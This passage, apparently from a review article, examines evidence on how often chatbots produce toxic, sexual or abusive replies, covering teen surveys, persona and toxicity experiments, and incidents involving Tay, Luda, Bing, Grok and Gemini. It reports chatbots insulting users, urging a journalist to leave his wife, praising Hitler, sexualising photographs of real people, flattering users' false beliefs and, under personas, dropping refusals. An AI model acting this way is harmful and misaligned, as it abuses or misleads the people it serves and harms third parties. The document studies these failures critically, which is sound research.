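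Companies' choices probably also affect what users complain about. Users who didn't want erotic role-play had reason to complain about Replika, which sold it, as did users who wanted sexual replies from Character.AI, which restricted them. Because these complaints reflect the gap between what users wanted and what they got, a service could produce a lot of sexual text and receive few complaints if nearly all its users had asked for it.

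Users of the same service can also make both complaints. A stricter filter for everyone would please the person who wanted a platonic friend but annoy the adult who wanted a love scene. An optional setting that reliably blocked sexual content would help the first without affecting the second. Replika had settings meant to do this, but reviewers complained that they did not work.

### Surveys of unwanted messages

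Unlike reviews, a survey of a representative sample can estimate how common problems are, because it also reaches people who had no problem or never complained. Three recent surveys asked young people about bad experiences with chatbots.

Common Sense Media, an American organisation that advises families about media, surveyed 1,060 teenagers in April and May 2025. Of those who used AI companions, 34% had felt uncomfortable with something the chatbot said or did, according to Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025). Hinduja and Patchin, who study cyberbullying, asked 3,466 American teenagers about 13 kinds of harm, and 47.1% had experienced at least one, according to Florida Atlantic University's *60% of U.S. Teens Have Tried AI Chatbots, 11.4% Use Them Daily*. *Talking to machines*, by Australia's online safety regulator eSafety, found that 20% of the children who had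 used an AI assistant or companion reported a potentially inappropriate or harmful interaction.

| Survey | Sample | Experience | Share of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media, in Axios | US, aged 13–17, 2025 | Discomfort at something the chatbot said or did | 34% |
| Hinduja and Patchin, in Florida Atlantic University | US, aged 13–17, published 2026 | At least one of 13 harms | 47.1% |
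| eSafety | Australia, aged 10–17, February–March 2026 | Potentially inappropriate or harmful interaction | 20% |

None of these figures measures the rate of unwanted sexual or abusive messages. A teenager could feel uncomfortable because a chatbot flirted, claimed to be human or asked where they lived. In Hinduja and Patchin's survey, the most common harm was a request for personal information that made the teenager uncomfortable (32.3%), and 23.1% felt manipulated or pressured. The university's summary mentions teenagers being drawn into inappropriate conversations but gives no percentage.

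The surveys also differ too much for the gap between 20% and 47.1% to show that American teenagers have worse experiences. Asking about 13 separate harms gives people 13 chances to say yes, which tends to raise the share who report at least one. If 2% of people ticked each box by mistake, independently of the others, 23% would report at least one harm that never happened. A careless respondent would probably tick several boxes, so the actual effect would be smaller.

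Surveys define "companion" differently. Common Sense Media included general assistants such as ChatGPT when teenagers used them as companions, and found that 72% of American teenagers had used a companion, according to Netsafe. The Australian survey separated companions from assistants, and its figure was 8%.

The university's summary gives 47.1% as the share who had experienced a harm, first among teenagers who had used chatbots and later among all the teenagers surveyed. *Setting Boundaries for AI Companions* (Gallagher, 2026) applies the figure to users. If that is correct, about 28% of all the teenagers surveyed had experienced a harm, since 60.2% had used a chatbot.

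Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026) found that 44% of 1,314 American teenagers had seen sexual pictures or videos that they believed AI had generated. Most of those teenagers had come across them on social media, so the finding is weak evidence of what chatbots send to their users.

Surveys could ask whether a chatbot had sent a sexual or abusive message, whether the user wanted it, and what the user had written beforehand. The answers would still depend on memory and honesty, but they would separate requested content from unwanted content. Without those questions, readers can easily confuse what the chatbot did with what the user did. For example, Gallagher first reports that chatbots encouraged 18.7% of users to do something unethical or illegal, as the university's summary also suggests. Later in the same article, Gallagher describes the 18.7% as users who tried to get such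 content from a chatbot by evading its filters.

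## Experiments that vary the prompt and measure the reply

People who complain about a chatbot's message rarely say exactly what they typed before it. In an experiment, researchers choose the input. They can give the same model two inputs that differ in one respect, such as a persona or an insult, and compare the replies. If the replies differ by more than chance would explain, the change in the input caused the difference.

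In the smuggler captain example, a researcher could keep the user's question about the cargo and delete the knife from the greeting. If the captain attacked just as often, the knife was not the reason for the attacks. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the researcher would have to run each version many times.

The rates in these experiments depend on which inputs the researchers chose, so they don't measure how often chatbots produce such content in ordinary use. Most of the experiments below measure toxicity with Perspective, which largely ignores sexual content.

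### Toxic text from harmless openings

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) reported the best-known early test in *RealToxicityPrompts*. They took about 100,000 sentences from web pages, cut each in half, and had five language models continue the first half. The models, which included GPT-2 and GPT-3, continued whatever text they received. They were not yet chatbots and had no training in refusing requests.

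The researchers generated 25 short continuations of each opening and called a continuation toxic if it scored at least 0.5. Depending on the model, between 44% and 60% of the harmless openings led to at least one toxic continuation. For toxic openings the range was 82% to 90%.

The rate for a single continuation is much lower. If every harmless opening had the same risk, a 50% chance of at least one toxic result in 25 tries would mean a 2.7% chance on each try. Some openings were riskier than others, so the true average must be higher, but the published figures don't show by how much.

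The harmless openings were also unusual. Gehman and colleagues drew equal numbers of sentences from four bands of toxicity, so about half of the full sentences were toxic, but only 22% of the openings were. More than a third of the harmless openings were therefore the first halves of toxic sentences, and a human reader might have guessed how some of them would end.

GPT-2 also produced toxic text without a prompt. When it generated texts this way in batches of 25, 33% of the batches contained at least one toxic text.

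In *Algorithmic bias*, Wyer and Black (2025) gave three versions of GPT-3, from February 2021 to April 2022, openings that differed by a single word, such as "Women can" and "Men can", and collected 90,000 continuations. A program sorted the text into topics. Sexualised violence was the largest topic for openings about women, while the topics for openings about men included superheroes, alcohol and urination.

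Since the openings were otherwise identical, the word "women" must have caused the difference. However, a sentence condemning rape could fall under the same topic label as one excusing it, so the result shows what the models associated with women more clearly than how often they wrote something abusive.

#### Two early chatbots

Si, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2022), in *Why So Toxic?*, tested systems built for conversation. They sent comments from 4chan's politics board and four Reddit communities to BlenderBot-small and TwitterBot, two small open chatbots, and scored each comment and its reply. They published the results as shares of all exchanges. Dividing by the number of comments of each kind gives the chance of a toxic reply:

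| Source of comments | Chatbot | After a non-toxic comment | After a toxic comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan politics board | BlenderBot-small | 7.3% | 11.3% |
| | TwitterBot | 3.7% | 15.3% |
| Reddit politics | BlenderBot-small | 1.2% | 6.5% |
| | TwitterBot | 1.7% | 13.1% |
| Reddit movies | BlenderBot-small | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| | TwitterBot | 1.0% | 8.1% |

A toxic comment always made a toxic reply more likely, by a factor of about 1.5 to 8, but at least 84% of toxic comments still received a non-toxic reply.

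In a table by Si and colleagues, 5.21% of all exchanges between BlenderBot-small and 4chan comments consisted of a non-toxic comment and a toxic reply. These exchanges made up 62% of the chatbot's toxic replies to 4chan, because non-toxic comments were much more common than toxic ones. In their text, Si and colleagues instead give 5.21% as the share of toxic replies that came from non-toxic comments.

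The classifier may have missed toxicity in some of those comments. Many concerned race, gender or politics, and a hateful insinuation in polite words can get a low toxicity score. Others seem to have been innocuous, such as generic questions about what somebody had meant by a remark. These sometimes produced toxic replies, perhaps because the model handled an unfamiliar word in the question badly.

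### Imitation of the training text

One explanation for toxic output is that models imitate toxic text in their training data. Gehman and colleagues estimated that 4.3% of the documents in GPT-2's training data were toxic, as were 2.1% of those in a public recreation of that dataset. These estimates show only that the models had toxic text to imitate, not that imitation caused the toxic output.

They then tested the idea directly by training GPT-2 further on either toxic or non-toxic web pages. The table shows how often at least one of 25 texts was toxic:

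| Version of GPT-2 | No opening | Harmless opening | Toxic opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 33% | 48% | 88% |
| After more non-toxic text | 9% | 23% | 59% |
| After more toxic text | 93% | 77% | 96% |

This is strong evidence for imitation, because the researchers changed the training text and the output changed as expected. But the toxicity was hard to remove, and nearly a quarter of harmless openings still led to toxic text after the extra non-toxic training. Blocking a list of swearwords and slurs helped even less, lowering that share from 48% to 43%, so most of the toxic text did not depend on those words.

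Later chatbots were also trained on a great deal of toxic text but rarely produce it in reply to ordinary requests, so imitation cannot fully explain their behavior. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehensive Assessment of Toxicity in ChatGPT*, scored GPT-4's replies for toxicity on 52,002 requests from a collection meant to resemble normal use. Only 13 replies, or one in 4,000, scored above 0.5.

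None of the 13 replies looks like spontaneous abuse. Some were responses to requests for an insult or an aggressive conversation, and others were answers to language questions that needed a rude word, such as a request for a synonym of "stupid". But all the requests were single messages without a persona, so the test would have missed anything that develops over a long role-play.

#### Creative writing

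The claim that creative writing doubles the toxicity of ChatGPT's replies comes from the same study. The average toxicity score was 0.036 for creative writing, 0.023 for requests for information and 0.018 for coding questions. Creative writing therefore scored twice as high as coding questions and about 1.6 times as high as requests for information. All these averages are very low, and a doubled average score does not mean twice as many toxic replies.

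The scores also don't show that asking for fiction made the model more hostile, because stories differ from code in almost every way and contain villains and arguments. A fairer test would give the model the same subject twice, once in a question and once in a request for a story.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues also warn that ChatGPT is more toxic in German. When they asked for insults, the German replies averaged 0.602 on Perspective and the English ones 0.406. But when they translated the German replies into English and paraphrased the English ones in the same way, the averages were 0.395 and 0.387. The simpler explanation is that Perspective gives German higher scores than equally toxic English, though translation may have softened the insults.

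#### A newer model that refused less

GPT-4 was milder than GPT-3.5 in some respects, but it scored higher when asked for insults in various literary styles. Given 20 such requests, GPT-4 answered all of them and averaged 0.478, while GPT-3.5 answered 86% and averaged 0.334. Zhang, Shen and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to GPT-3.5's refusals, but their numbers don't support this. Even if every refusal scored zero, GPT-3.5's answers would average only about 0.39, so refusals account for less than half of the gap.

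Whether this makes GPT-4 less safe depends on the request. It refused when asked to insult gay people or another identifiable group, and an alliterative insult aimed at nobody seems harmless. A model that refused all 20 would score better on a toxicity test but be less useful to a comic writer.

### How much a persona changes

In *Toxicity in ChatGPT*, Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues (2023) assigned 90 personas to GPT-3.5 Turbo in March 2023. Some were real people, from dictators to athletes, and others were descriptions such as "a terrible person". The researchers told the model to speak exactly like the persona, then usually asked it to say something bad about a country, religion, profession or other subject. They ran each combination five times and kept the highest toxicity score. In a second test, the model continued sentences from Gehman and colleagues' collection.

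| Persona | Toxicity when asked for a remark | Share of toxic requests answered | Toxicity when continuing a sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 13% | 0.09 |
| A good person | 0.06 | 17% | 0.09 |
| Businesspeople | 0.15 | 52% | 0.11 |
| Dictators | 0.40 | 86% | 0.16 |
| A terrible person | 0.64 | 94% | 0.49 |

The often-quoted sixfold increase is from 0.11 to 0.64. The request was for something nasty, so the increase does not show that the chatbot becomes hostile to polite users. The model usually declined without a persona and usually answered with one, which may account for much of the increase.

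The sentence test is closer to unprompted output because nobody asked for abuse, although about half of the sentence openings were already toxic. Playing a dictator raised the score in this test only from 0.09 to 0.16, but telling the model to be a terrible person still had a large effect. A creator who writes "cruel" into a character's description is therefore likely to get cruel replies, while a famous name may have much less effect.

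Zhang, Shen and colleagues found smaller effects with GPT-4. They gave it ten randomly chosen requests, first with no role and then with three sets of five roles:

| Role | Average toxicity, random requests | Highest score, random requests | Average toxicity, requests for insults |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.104 | 0.305 | 0.543 |
| Randomly chosen roles | 0.068 | 0.401 | 0.387 |
| Roles that had scored highest earlier | 0.192 | 0.840 | 0.503 |
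| Foul-mouthed film and television characters | 0.126 | 0.508 | 0.581 |

They conclude that the request matters more than the role, which is true of the averages, but the role made a large difference to the maximum score. With no role, no reply to a random request scored above 0.305, but one role produced a reply scoring 0.840. On a service with millions of conversations, even a rare reply like that would reach many users who had not asked for such content.

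The two studies used different characters and different requests, and the second tried only a few of each, so the smaller average effect does not prove that GPT-4 is less affected by personas than GPT-3.5 was.

More recent experiments, such as *Persistent Personas?* and the tests of Character.AI and similar platforms, also suggest that personas affect replies. But these experiments mostly start from risky messages, so they are better evidence of what characters go along with than of how they would respond to a harmless question.

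#### Why characters behave badly

A model that plays a bully well has to write things a bully would say, so it can produce abuse even when it understands the task correctly. The results for "a terrible person" and the drop in toxicity for "a good person" both fit this explanation.

A second possibility is that a persona makes the model less likely to refuse, whatever the character is like. When playing a businessperson, the model answered 52% of the toxic requests, compared with 13% with no persona, yet its remarks were hardly more toxic (0.15 compared with 0.11). A businessperson has no obvious reason to insult a religion, so the role seems to have made the model more willing to answer without making its replies much nastier. Both effects could occur when the model plays a character such as the captain, who has reason to threaten people and is also less likely to break off the scene.

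### ChatGPT in five parking disputes

In April 2026, a Lancaster University study attracted headlines about chatbots that retaliate. In *Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?*, Tantucci and Culpeper (2026) used five arguments about parking that had been filmed and posted on YouTube. They tested a version they call ChatGPT 4.0 (1.2025.203). OpenAI already had a newer model when they wrote.

The researchers worked through each argument one turn at a time. They gave ChatGPT the setting and everything the real people had said so far, then asked it for the most plausible response by one named speaker to another and had it explain its choice. Before asking for the next turn, they gave it the real person's words rather than its own.

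#### How rude the replies became

Tantucci and Culpeper scored each turn for rudeness. A stock insult earns two points, each rude word earns one, and addressing the other person as "you" earns one. They also adjusted for length, with longer turns scoring higher. "Idiot" on its own scores three before this adjustment, because it counts as both a stock insult and a rude word.

ChatGPT's turns were on average about half a point milder than the human ones and used less taboo language. They relied more on sarcasm and implied insults, which appeared in 27% of ChatGPT's turns and 9% of the human ones. When a driver threatened violence, for example, the real bystander swore at him, while ChatGPT wrote a line mocking him as a "real tough guy".

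Its turns also became ruder as the arguments went on, by roughly one point every 15 turns. Later turns included swearing, an insult about somebody's appearance and a threat to damage a car.

The one-point rise is hard to interpret because the scores are adjusted for length. In the study's worked examples, the adjustment subtracts 0.4 points from a turn of 6 words and adds 1.9 to a turn of 20 words, or about one point for every six extra words. ChatGPT could have gained a point over 15 turns just by writing slightly longer sentences. The threats and insults show that the wording did get worse in places, but the average does not show by how much.

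The study estimates an increase of 0.08 per turn, but its reported interval, 0.1 to 0.14, does not contain that estimate. If the lower limit was meant to be 0.01, the rise over 15 turns could be anything from 0.15 to 2.1 points.

#### Whether ChatGPT was hitting back

Lancaster University's *AI can give as good as it gets ... or better* says that AI systems "can learn to seek revenge". Euronews' *ChatGPT mirrors abusive language in heated conversations, study finds* (2026) says that ChatGPT ends up "striking back" against its opponent.

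Nobody in the experiment insulted ChatGPT. It was asked to work out what an angry person in a car park would say next. Tantucci and Culpeper argue that they asked it to respond, not to reproduce the conversations, but asking for the most plausible response by a particular speaker is asking for a prediction, and an accurate prediction would often be rude.

The researchers believe that the hostile conversation in ChatGPT's working memory gradually overrode its safeguards. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT may have been responding to the latest insult rather than the build-up, since each new turn tends to be ruder as a real argument heats up. The study cannot separate the two explanations because it had no calm arguments for comparison. Researchers could test them by presenting the same insult after twenty calm turns and after twenty hostile ones.

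ChatGPT was sometimes ruder than the people it was imitating. In one dispute, a second driver said "Excuse me" and asked somebody to move, but ChatGPT had this driver tell the others to get a grip. ChatGPT had wrongly predicted how polite a newcomer to the dispute would be, which is different from answering a rude user with something ruder.

Tantucci and Culpeper cite a 2025 experiment by Quan and Chen in which researchers were impolite to ChatGPT 4.0 directly. Its replies were less engaged than those to polite messages, but not clearly rude. This is better evidence about ordinary use than the parking disputes are.

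The disputes may be more relevant to role-play, where people do ask a chatbot to speak as somebody else. If a user's character trades insults for an hour with a captain played by the model, the model's task is much like ChatGPT's in the car park dispute.

### Following the tone or agreeing with the user

Even without a persona, a model may pick up the tone of its prompt. *GLaM* (2021), which describes a large Google language model, reports that the toxicity of the model's continuations closely followed the toxicity of the prompts. In the human-written sentences used in the test, by contrast, toxic first halves did not tend to have toxic second halves. The model's pattern is clear enough, but the comparison with human writing is weak because of how Gehman and colleagues selected the sentences.

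The link between the toxicity of a request and that of the reply seems weaker in later chatbots. Across GPT-4's replies to the 52,002 requests, the correlation between the two was 0.34. Zhang, Shen and colleagues conclude that a request's toxicity score is a poor predictor of the reply's.

Some tone-matching is deliberate. According to Viltovsky's *ChatGPT начал ругаться матом* ("ChatGPT has started swearing"), a Russian summary of a TechRadar article, ChatGPT avoids profanity by default under OpenAI's rules, but the context or style of a conversation can override this. The TechRadar journalist had complained strongly about characters in a television series, and ChatGPT joined in with harsher words. Reddit users reported similar replies. One said ChatGPT could not have been imitating them because they never swore.

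A tendency to agree with users could also explain the journalist's example. Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people may rate an answer more highly when it takes their side. A chatbot that learned to take the user's side would join in with a complaint whether or not the user was rude.

The best experimental evidence on chatbots agreeing with users comes from changing how models are trained. *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes and tell people what they want* (Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner, 2026) describes tests of chatbots trained to sound warmer. These chatbots were up to 30% less accurate and 40% more likely to endorse a user's false beliefs. The 40% increase is relative, so a chatbot that endorsed 10% of false beliefs before the training would endorse 14% after it.

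The finding concerns facts. Extending it to violence or sex is a guess, though a reasonable one for companion chatbots, which companies design to be warm. When Replika approved of a user hitting their brother with a belt, its reply was agreeable and contained no hostile language. A habit of agreeing would explain that reply better than imitation of the user's tone.

A simple experiment could separate a model's habit of matching the user's tone from its habit of agreeing with the user. One user could swear while making a plainly false claim, and another could make the same claim politely. A model that mainly matches tone would correct both users but swear at the first, while a model that mainly agrees would endorse the claim in both cases. Companies would benefit from knowing which habit their models have, since an instruction not to swear would not stop a model from agreeing with false claims.

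### How a chatbot's reply affects an abusive user

Some experiments instead vary the chatbot's reply and measure how the user responds. In *Empathy Is All You Need*, Chin, Molefi and Yi (2020) assigned each of 98 people one kind of verbal abuse to use, either insults, threats or swearing. Each person talked to three voice assistants, one that avoided the subject, one that showed empathy and one that counterattacked. People felt less angry and more guilty with the empathetic assistant than with the others.

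Chin and colleagues chose these emotions because earlier research links them to less aggression, but they did not measure whether anyone became less abusive. People who insult a machine because a researcher told them to may also feel differently from those who do it by choice.

Li, Soylu and Manning (2021), in *Large-Scale Quantitative Evaluation of Dialogue Agents' Response Strategies against Offensive Users*, studied people who had chosen to be offensive. Their chatbot was an entry in an Amazon competition, and people reached it by speaking to an Alexa device. Between May and August 2020, whenever the system detected an offensive remark, it used one of eight scripted strategies for the whole conversation. These are the results for six of them:

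| Chatbot's reply | Conversations | Share with another offensive remark |
|---|---|---|
| Declines to discuss it | 1,724 | 91.8% |
| Declines, then asks about something else | 1,759 | 46.6% |
| Declines, uses the person's name, then asks about something else | 860 | 40.6% |
| Says the remark is inappropriate, then asks about something else | 1,859 | 47.1% |
| Sympathises and apologises, then asks about something else | 1,814 | 43.2% |
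| Asks why the person said it | 1,755 | 95.2% |

Changing the subject roughly halved the share of people who offended again, even though those conversations lasted longer and so gave people more chances to offend. When the chatbot only declined, most people repeated themselves at once. A new question, such as who their favourite musician was, gave them something else to answer.

Asking people why they had said something did not make them reflect. But the 95.2% figure may overstate the failure, because someone who repeated an offensive remark to explain it would count as offending again.

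These results partly conflict with how observers judge such replies. In *A Crowd-based Evaluation of Abuse Response Strategies in Conversational Agents* (Cercas Curry and Rieser, 2019), people rated chatbots' responses to abuse, and polite refusal scored well with almost everyone. On Alexa, however, a polite refusal with nothing after it was among the least effective replies. Observers may be judging politeness, which does not necessarily stop abuse.

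Li, Soylu and Manning worry that politely changing the subject teaches people that abuse has no consequences. More than half of the offensive remarks were sexual, and Alexa had a female voice by default. Their results suggest that a chatbot can object without provoking more abuse. A reply that called the remark inappropriate before changing the subject worked about as well as one that only changed the subject (47.1% against 46.6%).

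The sympathetic reply included the words "Sorry to disappoint", so it is also relevant to the link between apologies and hostility in chatbot logs. If apologies themselves annoyed people, this reply should have done worse than the plain refusal followed by the same kind of question. It did 3.4 percentage points better, but the researchers made so many comparisons that the gap could be due to chance. The test does not isolate the effect of the apology, which came with sympathy and a new topic, and people might react worse to an apology for failing at a task.

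## Reported incidents and the rules companies set

Unlike experiments, public incidents combine real users, a finished product and the company's hidden settings. Companies sometimes explain afterwards what went wrong. Only they can inspect the instructions and training data, but they also have an interest in blaming someone else.

### Five incidents with different causes

#### Users teaching the chatbot: Tay, 2016

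On 23 March 2016, Microsoft launched Tay on Twitter, a chatbot that talked like an American teenager and was designed to learn from conversations. Within a day it was posting racist and sexist messages. Some of the messages repeated what users had told it to say, after they discovered that it would do so, and others were answers to questions. Le Jeune and colleagues reproduce an exchange in which a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened and Tay replied that "it was made up".

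Microsoft took Tay offline. Peter Lee, a vice-president, said a coordinated attack had exploited a weakness that the company had failed to foresee. This explains well why Tay repeated users' words, but it explains the Holocaust answer less well, because the question did not contain the denial. Earlier users may have taught Tay the denial, or it may have come from the original training text.

#### Training data: Luda, 2021

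Luda, a chatbot from the South Korean company Scatter Lab, played a 20-year-old student on Facebook Messenger. It said it hated lesbians when users asked about them. Some users shared tips for getting Luda into sexual conversations.

South Korea's privacy regulator found that Scatter Lab, the company behind the chatbot Luda, had used about 9.4 billion private messages from some 600,000 users of its other apps. Luda picked its replies from about 100 million sentences written by women in their twenties. Its hateful replies therefore probably came from real messages, which makes this an unusually clear case of harm from training data. The company withdrew Luda in January 2021 and released a rebuilt version in 2022. The regulator fined the company for misusing personal data, not for what Luda said.

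#### A long conversation: Bing, 2023

In February 2023 the *New York Times* journalist Kevin Roose talked to Microsoft's new Bing chatbot for about two hours. He asked it to describe its hidden, darker wishes, and it did. It then declared its love for him, which he had not asked for, and urged him to leave his wife. When he tried to change the subject, the chatbot returned to it.

Microsoft said that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model, and that it sometimes reflected the tone of the questions. The company limited users to five turns per session and 50 per day, and said that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. The limit prevented another session as long as Roose's, but it did not show whether the length of his session or his questions mattered more.

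#### A changed instruction: Grok, July 2025

Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, answers posts on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 a user asked which twentieth-century figure would best deal with a post that appeared to celebrate children's deaths in the Texas floods. Grok named Hitler, and in other posts it called itself "MechaHitler".

xAI apologised and explained that an update had restored old instructions for 16 hours. They told Grok not to worry about offending people and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. xAI removed them and stressed that the fault lay outside the language model. That may be right about the trigger. But the instructions xAI quoted did not mention Hitler, and a model with firmer training might have followed them and been merely rude.

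#### Direct requests: Grok, 2025–2026

From late December 2025, X users replied to photographs of women and asked Grok to undress the women or put them in bikinis. Grok posted the pictures publicly. Thurrott's *OpenAI is No Longer Working on ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT* notes that some such pictures showed children. xAI first restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers, then in mid-January said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing.

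Users clearly started these exchanges, but their requests did nothing to justify the outputs, because the person harmed was the one in the photograph, who took no part in the conversation. The first restriction still let paying users do the same thing.

#### An incident without a known cause

In November 2024, Google's Gemini told a graduate student in Michigan that he was a burden on society and should die. He had been asking for help with homework about problems older adults face. The exchange is among the best-documented cases of unprompted abusive output. The conversation was available through a public link, and his visible messages contained no request for abuse. Google called the reply nonsensical, said it broke company rules and promised to prevent similar ones, but did not publicly explain the cause.

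### What collections of incidents can count

Le Jeune and colleagues built RealHarm from the AI Incident Database, social media and news reports. They accepted only cases that involved text, had credible evidence behind them, and could harm the organisation that ran the chatbot. All or a large part of the conversation also had to be public.

They could then count what happened in their 68 cases:

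| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What did the organisation do? | Nothing in 69%, a fix in 19%, a complete shutdown in 12% |
| What caused the failure? | The model in 76%, deliberate abuse by users in 15%, other technical faults in 9% |
| What was the main harm to the organisation? | Reputation in 87% |

The selection includes only public cases, which explains much of this, because public cases almost always cause embarrassment. The 76% figure also does not mean that chatbots start most sexual or violent exchanges, because more than a third of the cases involve misinformation and the causes are not broken down by type of content.

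A chatbot's output can also harm the organisation that runs it, even when the user asked for that output. In January 2024 a customer of the delivery company DPD persuaded its chatbot to swear and to write a poem about how bad the company was. DPD then switched the AI feature off.

Le Jeune and colleagues also ran the 68 conversations through moderation tools. OpenAI's classifier flagged 8 and Perspective flagged 7, partly because neither tool is meant to detect false statements. GPT-4o, given a description of the ten hazard categories, flagged 61. The researchers tested for false alarms using harmless versions of the same conversations, but GPT-4o had drafted these, which may have made them easier for it to recognise.

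Their false positive rates are mislabelled. The 40% given for a tool called LLM Guard is the share of its flags that were wrong (35 of 87). A false positive rate is the share of harmless conversations that were flagged, which for LLM Guard is 51% (35 of 68).

Other collections include events that harmed nobody. The monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has an entry for an erotic chatbot that OpenAI never released, *OpenAI Halts Launch of Explicit Content Chatbot Amid Risk Concerns* (2026). Another entry, *ChatGPT Escalates to Abusive Language in Hostile Conversations, Study Finds*, covers the Lancaster University experiment on parking disputes, which the monitor classes as a "hazard", meaning a plausible future harm. Anyone who totalled the entries without checking that label would count a laboratory test as a case of abuse. Software wrote the explanations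 in both entries.

#### Why incidents do not give a rate

Reported incidents, like complaints, show that a failure can happen but not how often. The Gemini reply shows that a chatbot can produce abuse without provocation, but the rate could be one user in a thousand or one in a hundred million.

ChatGPT handled about 18 billion messages a week in mid-2025. If one reply in a billion were as bad as Gemini's, there would be 18 such replies a week. The public might hear about one of them or none, and a rate a hundred times higher could also lead to only one headline.

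Tay and Grok answered people in public on social networks, where journalists could search for more examples. When a companion chatbot threatens someone in a private session, the threat stays private unless the user posts it. A chatbot may therefore have more reported incidents only because it has more users or replies in public.

### What companies allow

The October 2025 rules from OpenAI (2025) set out what ChatGPT's models should refuse and who can change each default. "Root" rules are fixed, only OpenAI can change "system" rules, and a user or developer can override "user" rules with an explicit instruction.

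| Content | Rule | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content involving minors | Never, including in fiction | Root |
| Hateful content about protected groups | No, except to discuss or analyse it | Root |
| Erotica and extreme gore | No, except in artistic, scientific, news and similar contexts | System |
| Gratuitous abuse of individuals | Not by default, but allowed on request | User |

The exception for artistic contexts is narrow. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user requests a steamy story about two people having sex on a train, and the approved answer is a story with sexual tension but no explicit detail. But a model may translate or correct explicit text that the user supplies, as long as it adds nothing new and the text does not sexualise minors.

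Who an insult targets matters more than how harsh it is. A chatbot should roast a short, balding computer science professor who asks for it, but it should not write taunts for a pupil to use against a gay classmate. This rule follows the distinction between requested and directed abuse more closely than most classifiers do, because it considers whether the target has agreed to be insulted.

These rules describe intended behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not fully follow them, because training can lag behind the rules or produce unintended behaviour.

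Anthropic lets operators, the businesses that build on Claude, turn on depictions of violence for fiction writing. Claude may still hold back if the user appears to be a minor or the text would incite real violence. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives the standing instructions for its own apps in September, which tell Claude never to curse unless the user asks or curses a lot. If Claude follows them, some of its matching of users' tone is deliberate, like ChatGPT's.

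#### When Claude may end a conversation

In August 2025 Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end conversations in its consumer apps. Claude may do this only after repeated attempts to redirect an abusive user have failed, or if the user asks it to end the conversation. It should not end a conversation when somebody may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others.

When Claude ends an abusive conversation, the user can't send more messages in it but isn't banned, and can immediately start a new conversation or edit an earlier message and continue from there. Anthropic is highly uncertain whether models have welfare, and introduced the feature mainly as a precaution in case they do. In tests before release, Claude Opus 4 tended to end harmful simulated conversations when it could.

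Anthropic expects that nearly all users will never see Claude use its ability to end abusive conversations, which is described as a last resort. *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users*, an article in The Decoder, reports that its reporter tried to trigger the feature, but Claude kept talking. This is consistent with a last resort, though one attempt cannot show whether the threshold is too high.

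### OpenAI's unreleased adult mode

In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that ChatGPT would soon write erotica for verified adults. The company delayed the feature twice and then shelved it indefinitely in March 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026).

Some employees doubted that an erotic chatbot suited OpenAI's mission, and investors thought the risk to the company's reputation outweighed the likely income. Inquirer's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* adds that OpenAI wanted long-term research on explicit conversations and emotional attachment before deciding. According to *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), an article in the Brazilian newspaper Crítica, the feature still had no launch date in September 2026 and ChatGPT continued to restrict explicit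 requests, but OpenAI had not ruled the idea out.

### Rules and laws for minors

Character.AI made the most drastic change. On 29 October 2025 it announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat with its characters by 25 November. In the meantime it limited their chat time to two hours a day, and it introduced age checks. Teenagers could still use other features, such as guided interactive stories.

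The company was then facing a lawsuit over the death of a 14-year-old boy. According to Fortune (2025), the suit alleged that a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character had formed a sexually abusive relationship with him and pushed him to kill himself. In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle, so no trial established who had introduced the sexual content or what effect it had.

OpenAI continued to let teenagers use ChatGPT but gave them different rules. In December 2025 it published principles for users aged 13 to 17 that put their safety ahead of its other goals when these conflict. In August 2026 it began moving every user it identified as under 18 to ChatGPT for Teens, which avoids romantic language and does not imply that it has feelings (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT for Teens*). Two months later Common Sense Media called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after the product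 failed in five areas of testing (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*).

Besides relying on the model to refuse requests, companies also look for illegal material. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* (November 2026) announces a new detection tool and messages that interrupt harmful behaviour and direct people to help.

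Laws in force differ in whether they cover text:

- **California.** Since January 2026, companion chatbot operators have had to take reasonable measures to stop their chatbots showing known minors sexually explicit images or directly telling them to engage in sexual conduct. A written sex scene that does neither appears to fall outside this rule.
- **United Kingdom.** The Online Safety Act requires strong age checks on services that publish or generate pornography, but its definition excludes material consisting only of text.
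- **Australia.** Industry codes that took effect in March 2026 do cover sexually explicit conversations between companion chatbots and children.

The gap matters because the sexual role-play in the chatbot logs is mostly text. A company could follow the Californian and British rules on images and still let a chatbot write explicit scenes with a 15-year-old, although its own policies or other laws might forbid that.

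### Whether adults should get what they ask for

Adults can already buy erotic novels and watch explicit films. Sam Altman made the comparison with R-rated films when he said that OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*). An erotic scene between fictional adults has no obvious victim. Filters broad enough to stop erotica tend to block ordinary love scenes too, and refusals may push users to services that take less care over minors or real people. Rivals including xAI already offered more explicit material (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*).

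The objection to comparing chatbots with films is that a chatbot responds and adapts to one person, remembers what they like and is available all night. A critic quoted in Fortune worries about how this would affect relationships between people, especially since chatbots already tend to flatter their users. This is a good objection to treating an erotic companion like a film, but a weaker one for a single short story, so a company could permit the story and still restrict the companion.

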